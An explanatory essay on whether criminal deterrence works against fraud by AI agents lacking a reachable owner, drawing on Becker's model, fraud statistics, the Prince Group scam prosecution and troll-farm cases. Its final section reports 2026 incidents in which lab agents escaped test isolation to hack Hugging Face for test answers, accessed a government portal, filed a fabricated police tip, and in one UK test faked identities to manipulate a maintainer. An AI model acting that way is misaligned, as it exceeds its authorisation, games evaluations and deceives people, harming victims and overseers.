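# Can criminal law deter fraud by AI agents that have no reachable owner?

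## How the threat of punishment deters fraud, and four ways an agent can lack an owner to punish

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. An agent can do things that would be crimes if a person did them, such as fraud. States try to prevent fraud largely by threatening people with punishment. This requires a person whom the police can find and a court can convict, and there may be no such person behind an agent.

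Suppose an AI agent runs an investment scam. It writes to several thousand people on messaging apps, directs them to a trading site that displays invented profits, and collects their deposits in a cryptocurrency account. When the victims complain, the police might trace the agent to a small marketing firm that told it to bring in investors and didn't know how it was doing so. They might instead find a server that somebody rented under a false name, a named man in a country that does not extradite its citizens, or a man who died last year and whose agent kept running because nobody switched it off. The victims' losses are the same in all four cases, but the threat of prison could not have worked the same way in each.

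An agent's *principal* is the person or company it acts for, who could be held legally responsible for what it does. The *deployer*, who sets the agent running, is often also the principal, but the *developer*, who built the model or the agent software, usually is not. A principal is *reachable* if investigators can identify them, a court can make them appear, and a prosecutor can show that they were at fault.

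### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence is the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, distinguishes it from incapacitation, which prevents crime by keeping offenders in prison. The theory dates from Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and, according to *Getting Deterrence Right* (Mears and Stafford, 2025), has barely changed since. The economist Becker (1968) gave it its standard mathematical form in *Crime and punishment*, where he asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how heavily it should punish those it catches.

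To answer that he needed a model of the offender. In Becker's account a person commits an offence if the expected utility is higher than what he could get by putting his time and resources into something else. The expected utility of the offence is

$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where $Y$ is the income from the offence (including any satisfaction it brings), $f$ is the punishment expressed in money, $p$ is the probability of conviction and $U$ is the person's utility function. Prison has a money equivalent too: the earnings the prisoner forgoes plus the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption. For someone who is neutral about risk and has no better use for his time, the formula reduces to a simple comparison. He offends if $Y$ is greater than $pf$. The product $pf$ is the *expected penalty*.

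The probability $p$ is itself a product. Nagin breaks it into the chance of apprehension, of prosecution given apprehension, of conviction given prosecution and of a sanction given conviction. For online fraud a slightly different cut is more useful, since investigators can learn a suspect's name without being able to arrest him. An offender has to be traced, then brought to court, then convicted:

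$$p = p_{\text{traced}} \times p_{\text{court}} \times p_{\text{convicted}}$$

In a made-up example, investigators trace 30% of frauds of a certain kind, get 20% of the traced offenders into court, and convict half of those. Then $p$ is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03. To deter a fraud worth 50,000 dollars, the penalty has to be worse for the offender than losing 50,000 / 0.03, or about 1.67 million dollars. Few fraudsters could pay a fine of that size. Someone who has only 20,000 dollars is *judgment-proof* against it, meaning that he has too little money for the fine to deter him, so the threat has to be prison. If he values a year of freedom at 100,000 dollars, the sentence has to be nearly 17 years.

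If the chance of tracing falls by a factor of ten, to 0.03, and nothing else changes, the required penalty rises to about 16.7 million dollars, or 167 years in prison at the same rate. No one lives long enough to serve that sentence, so longer prison terms stop making up for a lower chance of tracing some way before that chance reaches zero. If any one of the three factors is zero, the expected penalty is also zero, whatever the sentence and however high the other two factors are.

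Becker explained why governments might choose low probabilities of conviction and harsh sentences. Police, judges and juries cost money, so if offenders respond only to the product $pf$, a state can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each one more heavily. With risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy in his model sets $p$ arbitrarily close to zero and raises $f$ to match. He thought this a promising explanation for the severe punishments and low conviction rates of the English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The policy deters crime only if $p$ stays above zero and offenders treat a small chance of a severe punishment as equivalent to a larger chance of a moderate one.

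### Certainty and severity in the evidence

Offenders mostly do not seem to treat the likelihood and severity of punishment as equivalent. Becker knew of the common view among judges that likelihood matters more, which in his model implies that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range. Later empirical work has broadly supported the judges. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2025) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

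The studies in Nagin's review found mixed effects from harsher penalties. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a similar group with one such conviction, a real effect but a very expensive one to achieve. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending did not drop detectably at age 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin. By contrast, in a randomised trial on people who owed court fines, the threat of an imminent and highly likely spell in jail got them to pay, even though the spell was short. Nagin concludes that it is the certainty of *apprehension* that deters. He specifies apprehension because almost none of the evidence concerns later stages, such as the chance of conviction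 once a case reaches court.

He explains the importance of apprehension partly by its social consequences. People who are arrested can lose their jobs and the good opinion of family and friends before any sentence, and these informal penalties may be far worse than the formal ones. Similarly, a company whose agent has defrauded people can suffer badly from public exposure even if no court could convict it, but a deployer nobody can identify avoids both exposure and conviction.

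Most of the studies concern street crime, so how far their findings apply to fraud is less clear than confident summaries suggest. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), for instance, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than punishment. Nagin believes that police deter mainly as what he calls sentinels, by standing where a crime might otherwise happen, but an online investment scam has no physical place for them to stand. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, possibly because fraudsters had less to fear from the police in the first place.

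Research on corporate crime is closer to the subject and more discouraging. *What works?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 58 studies, compared laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory policy as deterrents to corporate offending. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant effect. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, part of CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that grades crime-prevention practices, rates such strategies "Ineffective" against offending by both individuals and companies.

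There are also doubts about whether offenders are rational. Becker said he did not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation", but people do have to know roughly what they risk, and the Office of Justice Programs points out that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. Punishment can also backfire. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, a review of the theory and evidence, distinguishes 13 mechanisms by which punishment affects offending, of which 5 reduce it and 8 increase it. Mears and Stafford object that researchers usually study certainty on its own, although every real punishment combines a degree of certainty, severity and delay. They think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters at all. But they accept that extra severity may achieve little when certainty is low, and the argument about ownerless agents relies only on that part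 of the theory. It assumes that offenders are roughly indifferent to a punishment they are confident will never arrive, which doesn't require them to calculate precisely.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The last factor in the product, conviction, depends on what counts as guilt. Most crimes have two elements, described in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers. The *actus reus* is the wrongful act, and the *mens rea* is the guilty mind, which can be intention, knowledge, recklessness or, for some offences, negligence. Someone who causes harm by pure accident has usually committed no crime.

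Fraud is at the demanding end of this scale. The act is a scheme to get money or property by deception, and the guilty mind it requires is generally knowledge or intention. The US federal offence of health care fraud is typical. It carries up to ten years in prison for anyone who "knowingly and willfully" executes a scheme to defraud a health care benefit programme. *Knowingly* means that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, and *willfully* means that he also knew it was unlawful. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a defendant who deliberately avoids finding out the facts can still count as knowing them, but one who is careless does not.

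A person can be guilty of fraud in two ways. Primary liability falls on whoever commits the offence, including a person who orders an agent to swindle pensioners. According to Just Security, using AI leaves that person's liability essentially unchanged. Secondary liability falls on those who help or conspire with the offender. US prosecutors typically have to show that these people had specific intent, meaning that they wanted the crime to succeed.

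Two American prosecutions show how much that requires. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to get around the site's own rules and coached advertisers on wording. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a court convicted three more. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer who sells a general-purpose agent to anyone looks much more like FedEx. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime."

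Prosecutors have a little more scope when someone dies, because recklessness can be enough for a conviction. In *People v. Knoller*, a woman in California ignored repeated warnings and around 30 incidents involving her two dogs, and kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, though litigation over that charge reached the state's Supreme Court. The offences in that case did not require her to intend any harm, but a fraud statute that requires knowledge does not cover an agent's owner who was only reckless. Even when someone dies, criminal liability is hard to establish. A jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a Pinto fuel-tank fire, and after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company.

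### Four kinds of missing principal

Tracing the scam at the start of this section could lead to a marketing firm, a false name, a man abroad or a dead man. Each fails as a target for punishment for a different reason, and each removes a different factor from the product that determines deterrence.

| Principal | Situation | What happens to the probability of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Blameless | Known and within reach, but without a guilty mind | Conviction falls to zero or close to it |
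| Hidden | Guilty, but nobody can identify them | Tracing falls to zero or close to it |
| Out of reach | Identified, but beyond the court's power | Bringing to court falls to zero or close to it |
| Absent | Dead, dissolved as a company, or no longer in control of the agent | If dead or dissolved, nobody is left to try; if alive, punishment for the launch is possible but can no longer change what the agent does |

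An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, gives an example of the blameless case. A struggling hospital uses an agent to code its bills and submit them to the government, and instructs it to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After some months, the agent works out that the hospital will fail unless receipts rise, and starts assigning codes that inflate the bills. A billing clerk who knowingly did this would be committing health care fraud, but no human at the hospital knew. At worst, someone was negligent in not noticing, and the statute does not punish negligence. Charging the hospital itself does not obviously help, because corporate guilt in US law depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

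The blameless principal also fits Becker's model awkwardly. The hospital's managers never decided to commit fraud, so they never weighed the gain against the penalty, and the threat of punishment had no decision to change. The law could have influenced how closely they supervised the agent, but an offence that requires knowledge gives them little reason to supervise it well. It may even give them a reason to avoid checking closely, up to the point where that becomes willful blindness.

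Hidden and out-of-reach principals are ordinary criminals by comparison. They know what they are doing and make Becker's calculation, but with a very small chance of punishment. That chance is seldom exactly zero, because people who hide make mistakes and people whom one country shelters sometimes travel to another. The remedies differ, since police need better tracing to identify hidden principals and extradition treaties to reach those they have already identified abroad.

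### Deterrence at launch and in operation

When the principal is absent, it matters when the threat of punishment takes effect. The threat can influence a person who is deciding whether to start an agent (deterrence at launch), or it can later influence anyone or anything that could change what the running agent does (deterrence in operation). The two are hard to separate in a scam run by people, because they have to keep deciding to carry on, and any of them might get scared and stop. With an agent, people may make most of their decisions before it sends its first message.

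An *orphaned agent* is one that keeps running after its principal has died, disappeared or lost control of it. Suppose a man launches a fraudulent agent in January and dies in June, and the agent carries on without him. No threat to him can have any effect after June, but in January he had the same reasons as any other fraudster to fear the police. If the law failed to deter him, it failed for the usual reasons, not because he later died. The fact that an agent is orphaned therefore doesn't show that it was always beyond deterrence.

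The case is different if the man launches an honest agent in January to sell newsletter subscriptions, and it starts committing fraud in July, after his death. He had no crime in mind when he launched it, and no one ever weighed a penalty for this fraud. At launch, the threat of punishment can deter a person only from fraud they intend or can foresee.

While a principal is alive and able to switch the agent off, the threat keeps some force in operation as well, since leaving the agent running is itself a choice. That force disappears when he loses the password, or if he built the agent so that he could not stop it. A deployer who does the latter deliberately has still made a decision at launch, and a prosecutor could hold it against him. (Whether a threat aimed at the agent rather than at any human could alter its behaviour is a separate dispute.)

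### Is there always someone?

One view is that every agent has a responsible person behind it, because somebody built it, somebody launched it and somebody profits from it, and the difficulty is the familiar one of finding them. Becker's model lends this some support. A fraud is worth launching only if the gain reaches the person who launches it, and investigators can follow the money along the same route. The law may also change. The Mondaq analysis expects the gap around blameless principals to close in time, either as jurors become used to agents and change their idea of what it means to act "knowingly", or as legislatures lower the mental element of some offences to negligence or abolish it.

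The opposing view is that some agents will have no one to threaten with punishment. Both positions appear in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article by Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy. Knobel first considers a fraudster who uses AI to design a chain of shell companies under invented names. He says a human should still ultimately benefit from such a scheme. He then imagines an agent instructed to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test its design by selling the shoes, so it sets up a company under a false identity and opens accounts to take payment. Knobel goes further and describes "humanless companies", which agents create and run by themselves. Such an agent might also sell drugs, and no sanction on a human would deter it. Knobel gives no real example and describes the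 article as exploratory. He suggests that such companies could already exist without anyone noticing, since few countries have public registers of who really owns a company.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is almost certainly a human somewhere in an agent's history, because agents do not yet arise without one. But deterrence requires a person who had a guilty mind, expected that the police might come, and could act differently because of it. Whoever wrote the shoe prompt had no guilty mind, and a well-hidden deployer does not expect the police. The argument from profit is strong for a fraudster who wants to spend the money. It is weaker for a *self-funding agent*, which pays its computing costs out of what it takes and may never send anything to a human, and weaker still for an influence operation, whose sponsor may not want any money back.

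The optimists have a good reply about blameless principals, since a legislature can make careless supervision of an agent a crime, but no change in the law can bring a dead principal to court. The remaining cases matter less if human scammers already run very little risk of punishment, because an agent without an owner then removes very little deterrence.

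## Scam compounds and troll farms run by people: how much deterrence there is to lose

Going by official figures, the direct threat of prosecution for fraud is already weak. In England and Wales the police charge someone for about one recorded fraud in 220. But being illegal adds other costs for organised fraud, which has to hide its staff, bribe officials and launder its takings. Several of those costs depend on it having staff.

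### Reported losses and the charge rate

Americans reported losing 20.877 billion dollars to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The figure comes from the annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Fraud made up 17.7 billion dollars of those losses. The largest category in IC3's table was investment fraud, at 8.6 billion dollars, or roughly 118,000 dollars for each of its 72,984 complaints. IC3 also counted complaints involving AI for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of 893 million dollars, according to FOX 5 New York's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 4% of total losses, though many victims cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them.

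Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true loss for 2025 at 148.2 billion dollars, over seven times the reported sum, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). An estimate so far above the reported figure is only a rough guide. The FBI's totals measure losses rather than convictions, so they are little help in judging the risk a fraudster runs.

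The English and Welsh data are better for that purpose. In the year to March 2025, the national reporting centre and two industry bodies recorded 1,225,778 frauds, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which screens these reports for workable leads, referred 50,715 of them (4%) to police forces. The police closed 5,530 fraud cases with a charge or summons that year, equal to 0.45% of the frauds recorded. The rate for other crimes with a victim, such as theft and assault, was 6.3% that year and 7.3% the following year, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), which has no fraud chapter because the police were moving to a new reporting system.

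The 0.45% is a rough measure. Investigations can take years, so the charges and the recorded frauds are not the same cases, and a charge is not a conviction. Industry bodies reported over 900,000 of the recorded frauds. Counting only the 299,046 that victims reported to the national centre would give a charge rate of at most 1.8%. Some agencies outside the police also bring fraud cases without reporting the results. None of these corrections brings the charge rate for fraud close to the rate for other crimes.

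The police recorded 42,847 outcomes for fraud that year. In 12,552 of them, the investigation found no suspect. In another 13,026, more than twice the number of charges, the police had a suspect and a victim willing to help but not enough evidence. All of these were among the few frauds the bureau considered promising enough to refer. The Home Office attributes the low numbers to gangs that operate from overseas and to the anonymity of online fraud, which leaves little physical evidence. Hidden and out-of-reach principals are therefore already normal in online fraud, even without AI agents.

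If 0.45% were the probability of punishment in Becker's model, deterring a $50,000 fraud would take a penalty of about $11 million, or 111 years in prison for someone who values a year of freedom at $100,000. This makes the law look weaker than it is against career fraudsters, who take the risk again with every victim. If each fraud carried an independent 0.45% chance of a charge, someone who committed 100 frauds would have a 36% chance of being charged at least once. But the chances are surely not independent, because a careless local fraudster probably gets caught fairly soon, while a well-run foreign gang may never be caught. The average therefore describes neither well.

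Charges for fraud rose by 49% in the year to March 2025. In the same year, the victim survey run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) produced its highest estimate of fraud since it began covering fraud in the year to March 2017. One year of data is not enough to tell whether the extra charges deterred anyone, but they did not reverse the trend.

### The case against the Prince Group

In the largest recent prosecution of organised online fraud, a Brooklyn grand jury indicted Chen Zhi in October 2025 for conspiracy to commit wire fraud and to launder money. Chen is the founder and chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with offices and a bank. *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (US Department of Justice, 2025) alleges that from about 2015 he and his executives ran at least ten compounds in Cambodia, where trafficked workers carried out investment scams under threat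 of violence. The workers' main method was "pig butchering". A scammer writes to a stranger, often pretending to have the wrong number, builds trust over weeks or months, and steers the victim to a fake trading site that shows invented profits. When the victim has no more to give, the scammer disappears. Chen has not yet faced these allegations in an American court.

According to the prosecutors, the group ran fraud on an industrial scale. One ledger assigned types of scam to particular buildings and floors, including "Vietnamese order fraud" and the "European and American market". Two facilities held 1,250 phones that controlled 76,000 social media accounts. The group warned staff in writing against profile pictures of women who looked "too beautiful", since these might give a fake account away. In 2022 one executive boasted that in 2018 the group had been earning over $30 million a day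 from these scams and related business.

When the charges became public, Chen was at large. He held citizenship of five countries, and the indictment describes bribes and political connections that protected his business in several. He remained an out-of-reach principal for less than three months. Cambodia arrested him on 6 January 2026 and deported him to China, according to The Straits Times' *Woman allegedly linked to transnational scam syndicate Prince Holding Group charged*. Two other senior figures followed in April and June, according to *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

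Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July, and prosecutors later added a count of intentional injury that could carry the death penalty, according to CNA's *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*. *캄보디아 프린스그룹 창업자 천즈 정식 체포*, in the Korean newspaper Asia Today, lists the other suspected offences as fraud, running illegal casinos, illegal business operations and copyright infringement. Japanese police have arrested the group's suspected second-in-command for falsifying documents, and prosecutors in Singapore charged another alleged associate in November 2026. Press coverage that month mentioned Chen's arrest and deportation but no trial.

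So a principal who is out of reach today may be reachable later. But if the scams began when the indictment alleges, Chen profited for about ten years before anyone arrested him. It is unclear how much the American indictment contributed to his arrest, because the Cambodian government credited months of joint investigation with China. Which state punishes a fraudster matters little for deterrence, provided that someone starting out in 2015 could have foreseen the punishment. If Chen was buying watches for senior officials and receiving warnings of police action, as prosecutors allege, he had good reason to think he would not be arrested.

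The authorities reached the money sooner. On the day they announced the charges, prosecutors also filed a civil forfeiture complaint against about 127,271 bitcoin, which the US Department of Justice valued at about 15 billion dollars. Such a complaint targets the property rather than its owner. The lawyer Cioffi (2026) explains in *Byteing Back* that the coins were already in US government custody and that the case continues wherever Chen stands trial, with victims filing claims to a share. The coins were worth about 7.7 billion dollars at the bitcoin price of 60,459 dollars shown on 26 November 2026 by Basis Desk's *DOJ Forfeits $674K in Crypto Fraud Seizure* (2026). Even at the original value, the seizure equals only 500 days of the income that the executive boasted of.

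Other governments froze assets too. In May 2026 a Hong Kong court ordered a freeze on property and assets worth over 9 billion Hong Kong dollars (1.15 billion US dollars) held by Chen, his companies and people tied to him, as CNA reports. Singapore had seized or blocked more than 700 million Singapore dollars' worth by November. None of these steps required a conviction, or even Chen's presence. (Whether forfeiture would work as well against an agent's money is a matter for a later section.)

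### Whether the compounds closed

Cambodia's government says it has been closing scam compounds. Its anti-scam commission told diplomats in November 2026 that since July 2025 it had taken action at 972 suspected sites, prepared 568 cases for court, charged and detained 5,032 suspects, and sent 23,760 foreigners home. *18 sòng bạc liên quan Prince Group bị thu hồi giấy phép*, a Vietnamese report from Báo Mới, gives these figures and also covers the revocation of 18 casino licences linked to the Prince network. The figures are the government's own, and they don't show how many sites reopened or how many operators left before the police arrived.

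Some of the business seems to have continued. In May 2026, four months after Chen's arrest, Cambodian police raided two buildings linked to him in central Phnom Penh and detained 104 people, though the raid does not prove that scams were running there. In November the US Treasury imposed sanctions on four people and 41 companies tied to the group. It accuses one of the four, a Malaysian businessman, of helping to run a scam network in Madagascar that took over 400,000 dollars from Americans, according to another Vietnamese report, Soha's *Mỹ giáng đòn trừng phạt vào cá nhân, công ty*. That network is tiny compared with the alleged Cambodian operation, and it may have existed before the crackdown rather than moved because of it. Announcing the sanctions, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said online scam organisations were still taking billions of dollars from victims in the United States.

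The case shows that states can break up the leadership of one very large group when several of them want to. There is no good evidence so far that total fraud fell as a result, and full-year loss figures for 2026 do not exist yet.

### Influence operations and the limits of prosecution

Criminal law has less reach over influence operations, which try to sway public opinion in another country while hiding who is speaking. Lying about politics and posting under a false name are both mostly legal in the United States. A foreign government can therefore run much of an influence campaign without committing a crime, and prosecutors who want to stop it have to find a related offence to charge.

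The best-known attempt was the February 2018 indictment of the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election. Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged the agency, two companies that allegedly funded it, and 13 Russians, including the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. The main charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that police foreign spending in elections, register foreign agents and issue visas. Mueller also charged some defendants with conspiracy to commit bank and wire fraud or with identity theft, because the operation had allegedly opened accounts in the names of real Americans. According to the indictment, the agency employed hundreds of people, and the monthly budget of the wider project exceeded $1.25 million by September 2016.

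Russia does not extradite its citizens, so none of the 13 was likely to appear. But one of the companies, Concord Management and Consulting, sent American lawyers to plead not guilty. As a defendant, it was entitled to see evidence against it, yet it had nobody in the country to imprison and no obvious assets there to pay a fine. In March 2020, weeks before the trial, the Justice Department dropped the charges against Concord Management and its sister company, Concord Catering. It argued that Concord was using the case to learn how the United States detects foreign interference while running no real risk of punishment. The department kept the charges against the agency and the 13 individuals. Concord was more judgment-proof than a poor fraudster, because prosecuting it carried more risk for the government than for the company.

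Other measures achieved some of what prosecution could not. The US Treasury sanctioned the agency in March 2018, and Facebook removed pages and accounts it attributed to the agency the following month. Sanctions make it harder to use banks and to travel, and removing accounts destroys an audience that took time to build. Both can be done without proving a crime to a jury, but they don't put anyone in prison.

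A later Russian operation needed fewer people. In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a "bot farm", which used AI to create fictitious people, many supposedly American. It alleged that an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised the software's development, and that a Russian intelligence officer later ran the network. X suspended the accounts. The legal basis for the seizure was the operators' purchase of the domains in breach of US sanctions and money-laundering law, not their propaganda, and the department announced no charges against any person. Influence operations run from a protected country ordinarily end this way, so there was little deterrence to lose when software replaced the human writers.

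### What the threat still costs organised fraud

Fraud, by contrast, is a crime almost everywhere, and even a small chance of arrest changes how its operators have to run the business. Unlike a legal call centre, a scam compound cannot safely advertise its jobs honestly, sue an employee who steals or keep its takings in an ordinary bank account.

Staff are the most obvious expense. According to the indictment, the Prince Group's workers came to Cambodia looking for jobs and ended up in dormitories behind high walls and barbed wire. Prosecutors quote Chen's instructions about people who had caused trouble: "we must keep an eye on them and not let them run away." Illegality only partly explains this confinement, because forced labour is also cheap and some scam workers join willingly. But an employer who cannot describe the work truthfully has to pay willing criminals more or deceive and confine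 other people, which takes recruiters, guards and buildings. An agent that writes the messages needs none of these, and it does not suffer, which is the one clear gain from the change.

A compound with thousands of residents is also impossible to hide from the local police, so it can survive only where officials protect it. Chen's group allegedly spent heavily on that protection. One of his ledgers recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements to associates for bribes and luxury purchases, and an executive bought a foreign official a yacht worth more than 3 million dollars. The group also had a "risk control" function to watch investigations and bargain with the police. It could afford all this on its claimed income of 30 million dollars a day, or about 11 billion a year, so paying for protection reduced its profits without putting it out of business.

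Fraudsters who use AI agents avoid much of the cost of protecting compounds from the police. The agents can run on rented servers in several countries at once, with no building for the police to surround. Whoever deploys them might still want to live in a country that will not extradite them, but protecting one person costs less than protecting ten compounds.

Laundering costs are harder to eliminate. Victims pay from banks and exchanges, and a fraudster who wants a house or a car has to turn the proceeds into money whose source he can explain. The Prince Group allegedly used professional launderers as well as its own gambling and cryptocurrency-mining businesses. According to Cioffi, the FBI traced much of the laundering to accounts and shell companies linked to Brooklyn. Replacing the people who chat with victims doesn't replace the people who open accounts, and some of those probably live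 where the police can arrest them. Laundering costs fall only if the proceeds stay in cryptocurrency and nobody needs to spend them on anything except more computing.

Insiders are a danger to any criminal business. In July 2024 an executive told Chen that a finance worker had fled with company funds, and that "both the mafia and government are ready to be mobilized" to find him. The group could hardly sue him to recover the money. Anyone who flees such a business also takes knowledge that a prosecutor could use. The indictment mentions seven unnamed co-conspirators, any of whom might testify in return for a lighter sentence. But exposure by insiders does not depend entirely on criminal law. The activist Lyudmila Savchuk took a job at the Internet Research Agency to reveal what it did, although the work was not a crime in Russia. Someone running agents alone has no employees who could steal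 from him, inform on him or take the job in order to expose him.

Employing staff also creates a paper trail. The floor-by-floor ledger and the advice on profile photos existed because managers had to direct thousands of people and check what they earned. Prosecutors now cite such records to show that Chen knew about the fraud. An agent may keep far more detailed logs than any employee, but the only entry from its deployer could be one vague instruction to bring in investors. Such logs would help investigators reconstruct the fraud but would not prove that the deployer intended it.

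Most of these savings come from automation, and a fraudster gets them even if the police know where he lives. When an agent has no reachable principal, the remaining risk of arrest disappears. On the English and Welsh figures, that risk is very small for the average fraud. It was evidently larger for the head of a ten-compound network that several governments wanted to break up, but such a network was also much easier to notice than a few agents on rented servers would be.

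## The 2026 break-ins by AI laboratories' own agents: owners traced, guilt hard to show

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers and sent false information to public bodies. These were not frauds for gain, since nobody made money from them, and both companies say they were unintended. They matter for fraud because they are real cases in which the principal, the company running the agent, appears blameless. Both companies were also easy to find and bring to court, and they had plenty of money. If the threat of punishment deters anyone whose agent misbehaves, it should deter them.

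### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to the test. In its first public admission, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called finding those answers "a rather narrow testing goal". It had left off the safeguards that its public products carry to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answers, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

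In June, another OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public medical spending, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

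Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. The prompt had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic says a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left access on. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic had also turned off its usual safeguards for the tests and says they would have blocked this behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

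The company's next disclosure, in October, involved false statements rather than break-ins. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on one. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the model's assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Police called the tip "entirely fabricated", according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). A spam filter caught the tip, and no investigator saw it. An Anthropic agent also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, and the department processed none of them.

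The murder tip comes closest to fraud, because it was a false statement to people who might have acted on it. An agent went further towards deceiving a particular person in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute found unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. In the most serious cases, without being asked to, an agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate a human software maintainer into accepting malicious code. An agent told to bring in investors could plausibly use the same methods on them.

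### How the owners came to light

The delays differ a good deal between the cases.

| Incident (2026) | Agent acted | Developer made the connection | Developer told the victim | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

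The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and follow the Australian calendar. The agent got in on 18 June US time, and counting from that date to the Australian date of the notice gives 84 days. In both slow cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the Medicare intrusion and another four to report it. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the police tip and nine days to report it.

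Hugging Face was the only one of these victims known to have detected the problem itself. It announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it was affected, apparently without suspecting its own agents, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Three days later an internal alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity. OpenAI realised that it was responsible only after it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some access the agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled it because of the attack.

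The other victims depended on the developers to tell them. Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then they found it in their records. Australia's government learned about the Medicare portal from an email to a general inbox, which took several days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Anthropic searched 481 million of its transcripts for cases where its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No police force could have run that search without the company's help or a very broad court order.

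Outsiders have had less success on their own. The research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website but could only tentatively link it to OpenAI's agents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warning signs in May and June.

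These incidents support the claim that investigators can always find a principal, but less strongly than they first seem to. The public knows about them because somebody traced them. An agent's false tip that no developer looked for would still be in a spam folder, missing from any count of failures. The companies also had little reason to hide, because they believed they had committed no crime and silence would have looked much worse if the truth had come out later. A deployer who had launched an agent to steal would have good reason to delete any logs he had kept.

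### An act without a guilty mind

Once the owner is known, the main American statute for prosecuting it is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The access would be easy to prove, because OpenAI has published a timeline of its agents' movements through Hugging Face's servers. But the prosecutor would also have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew about the access or meant it to happen.

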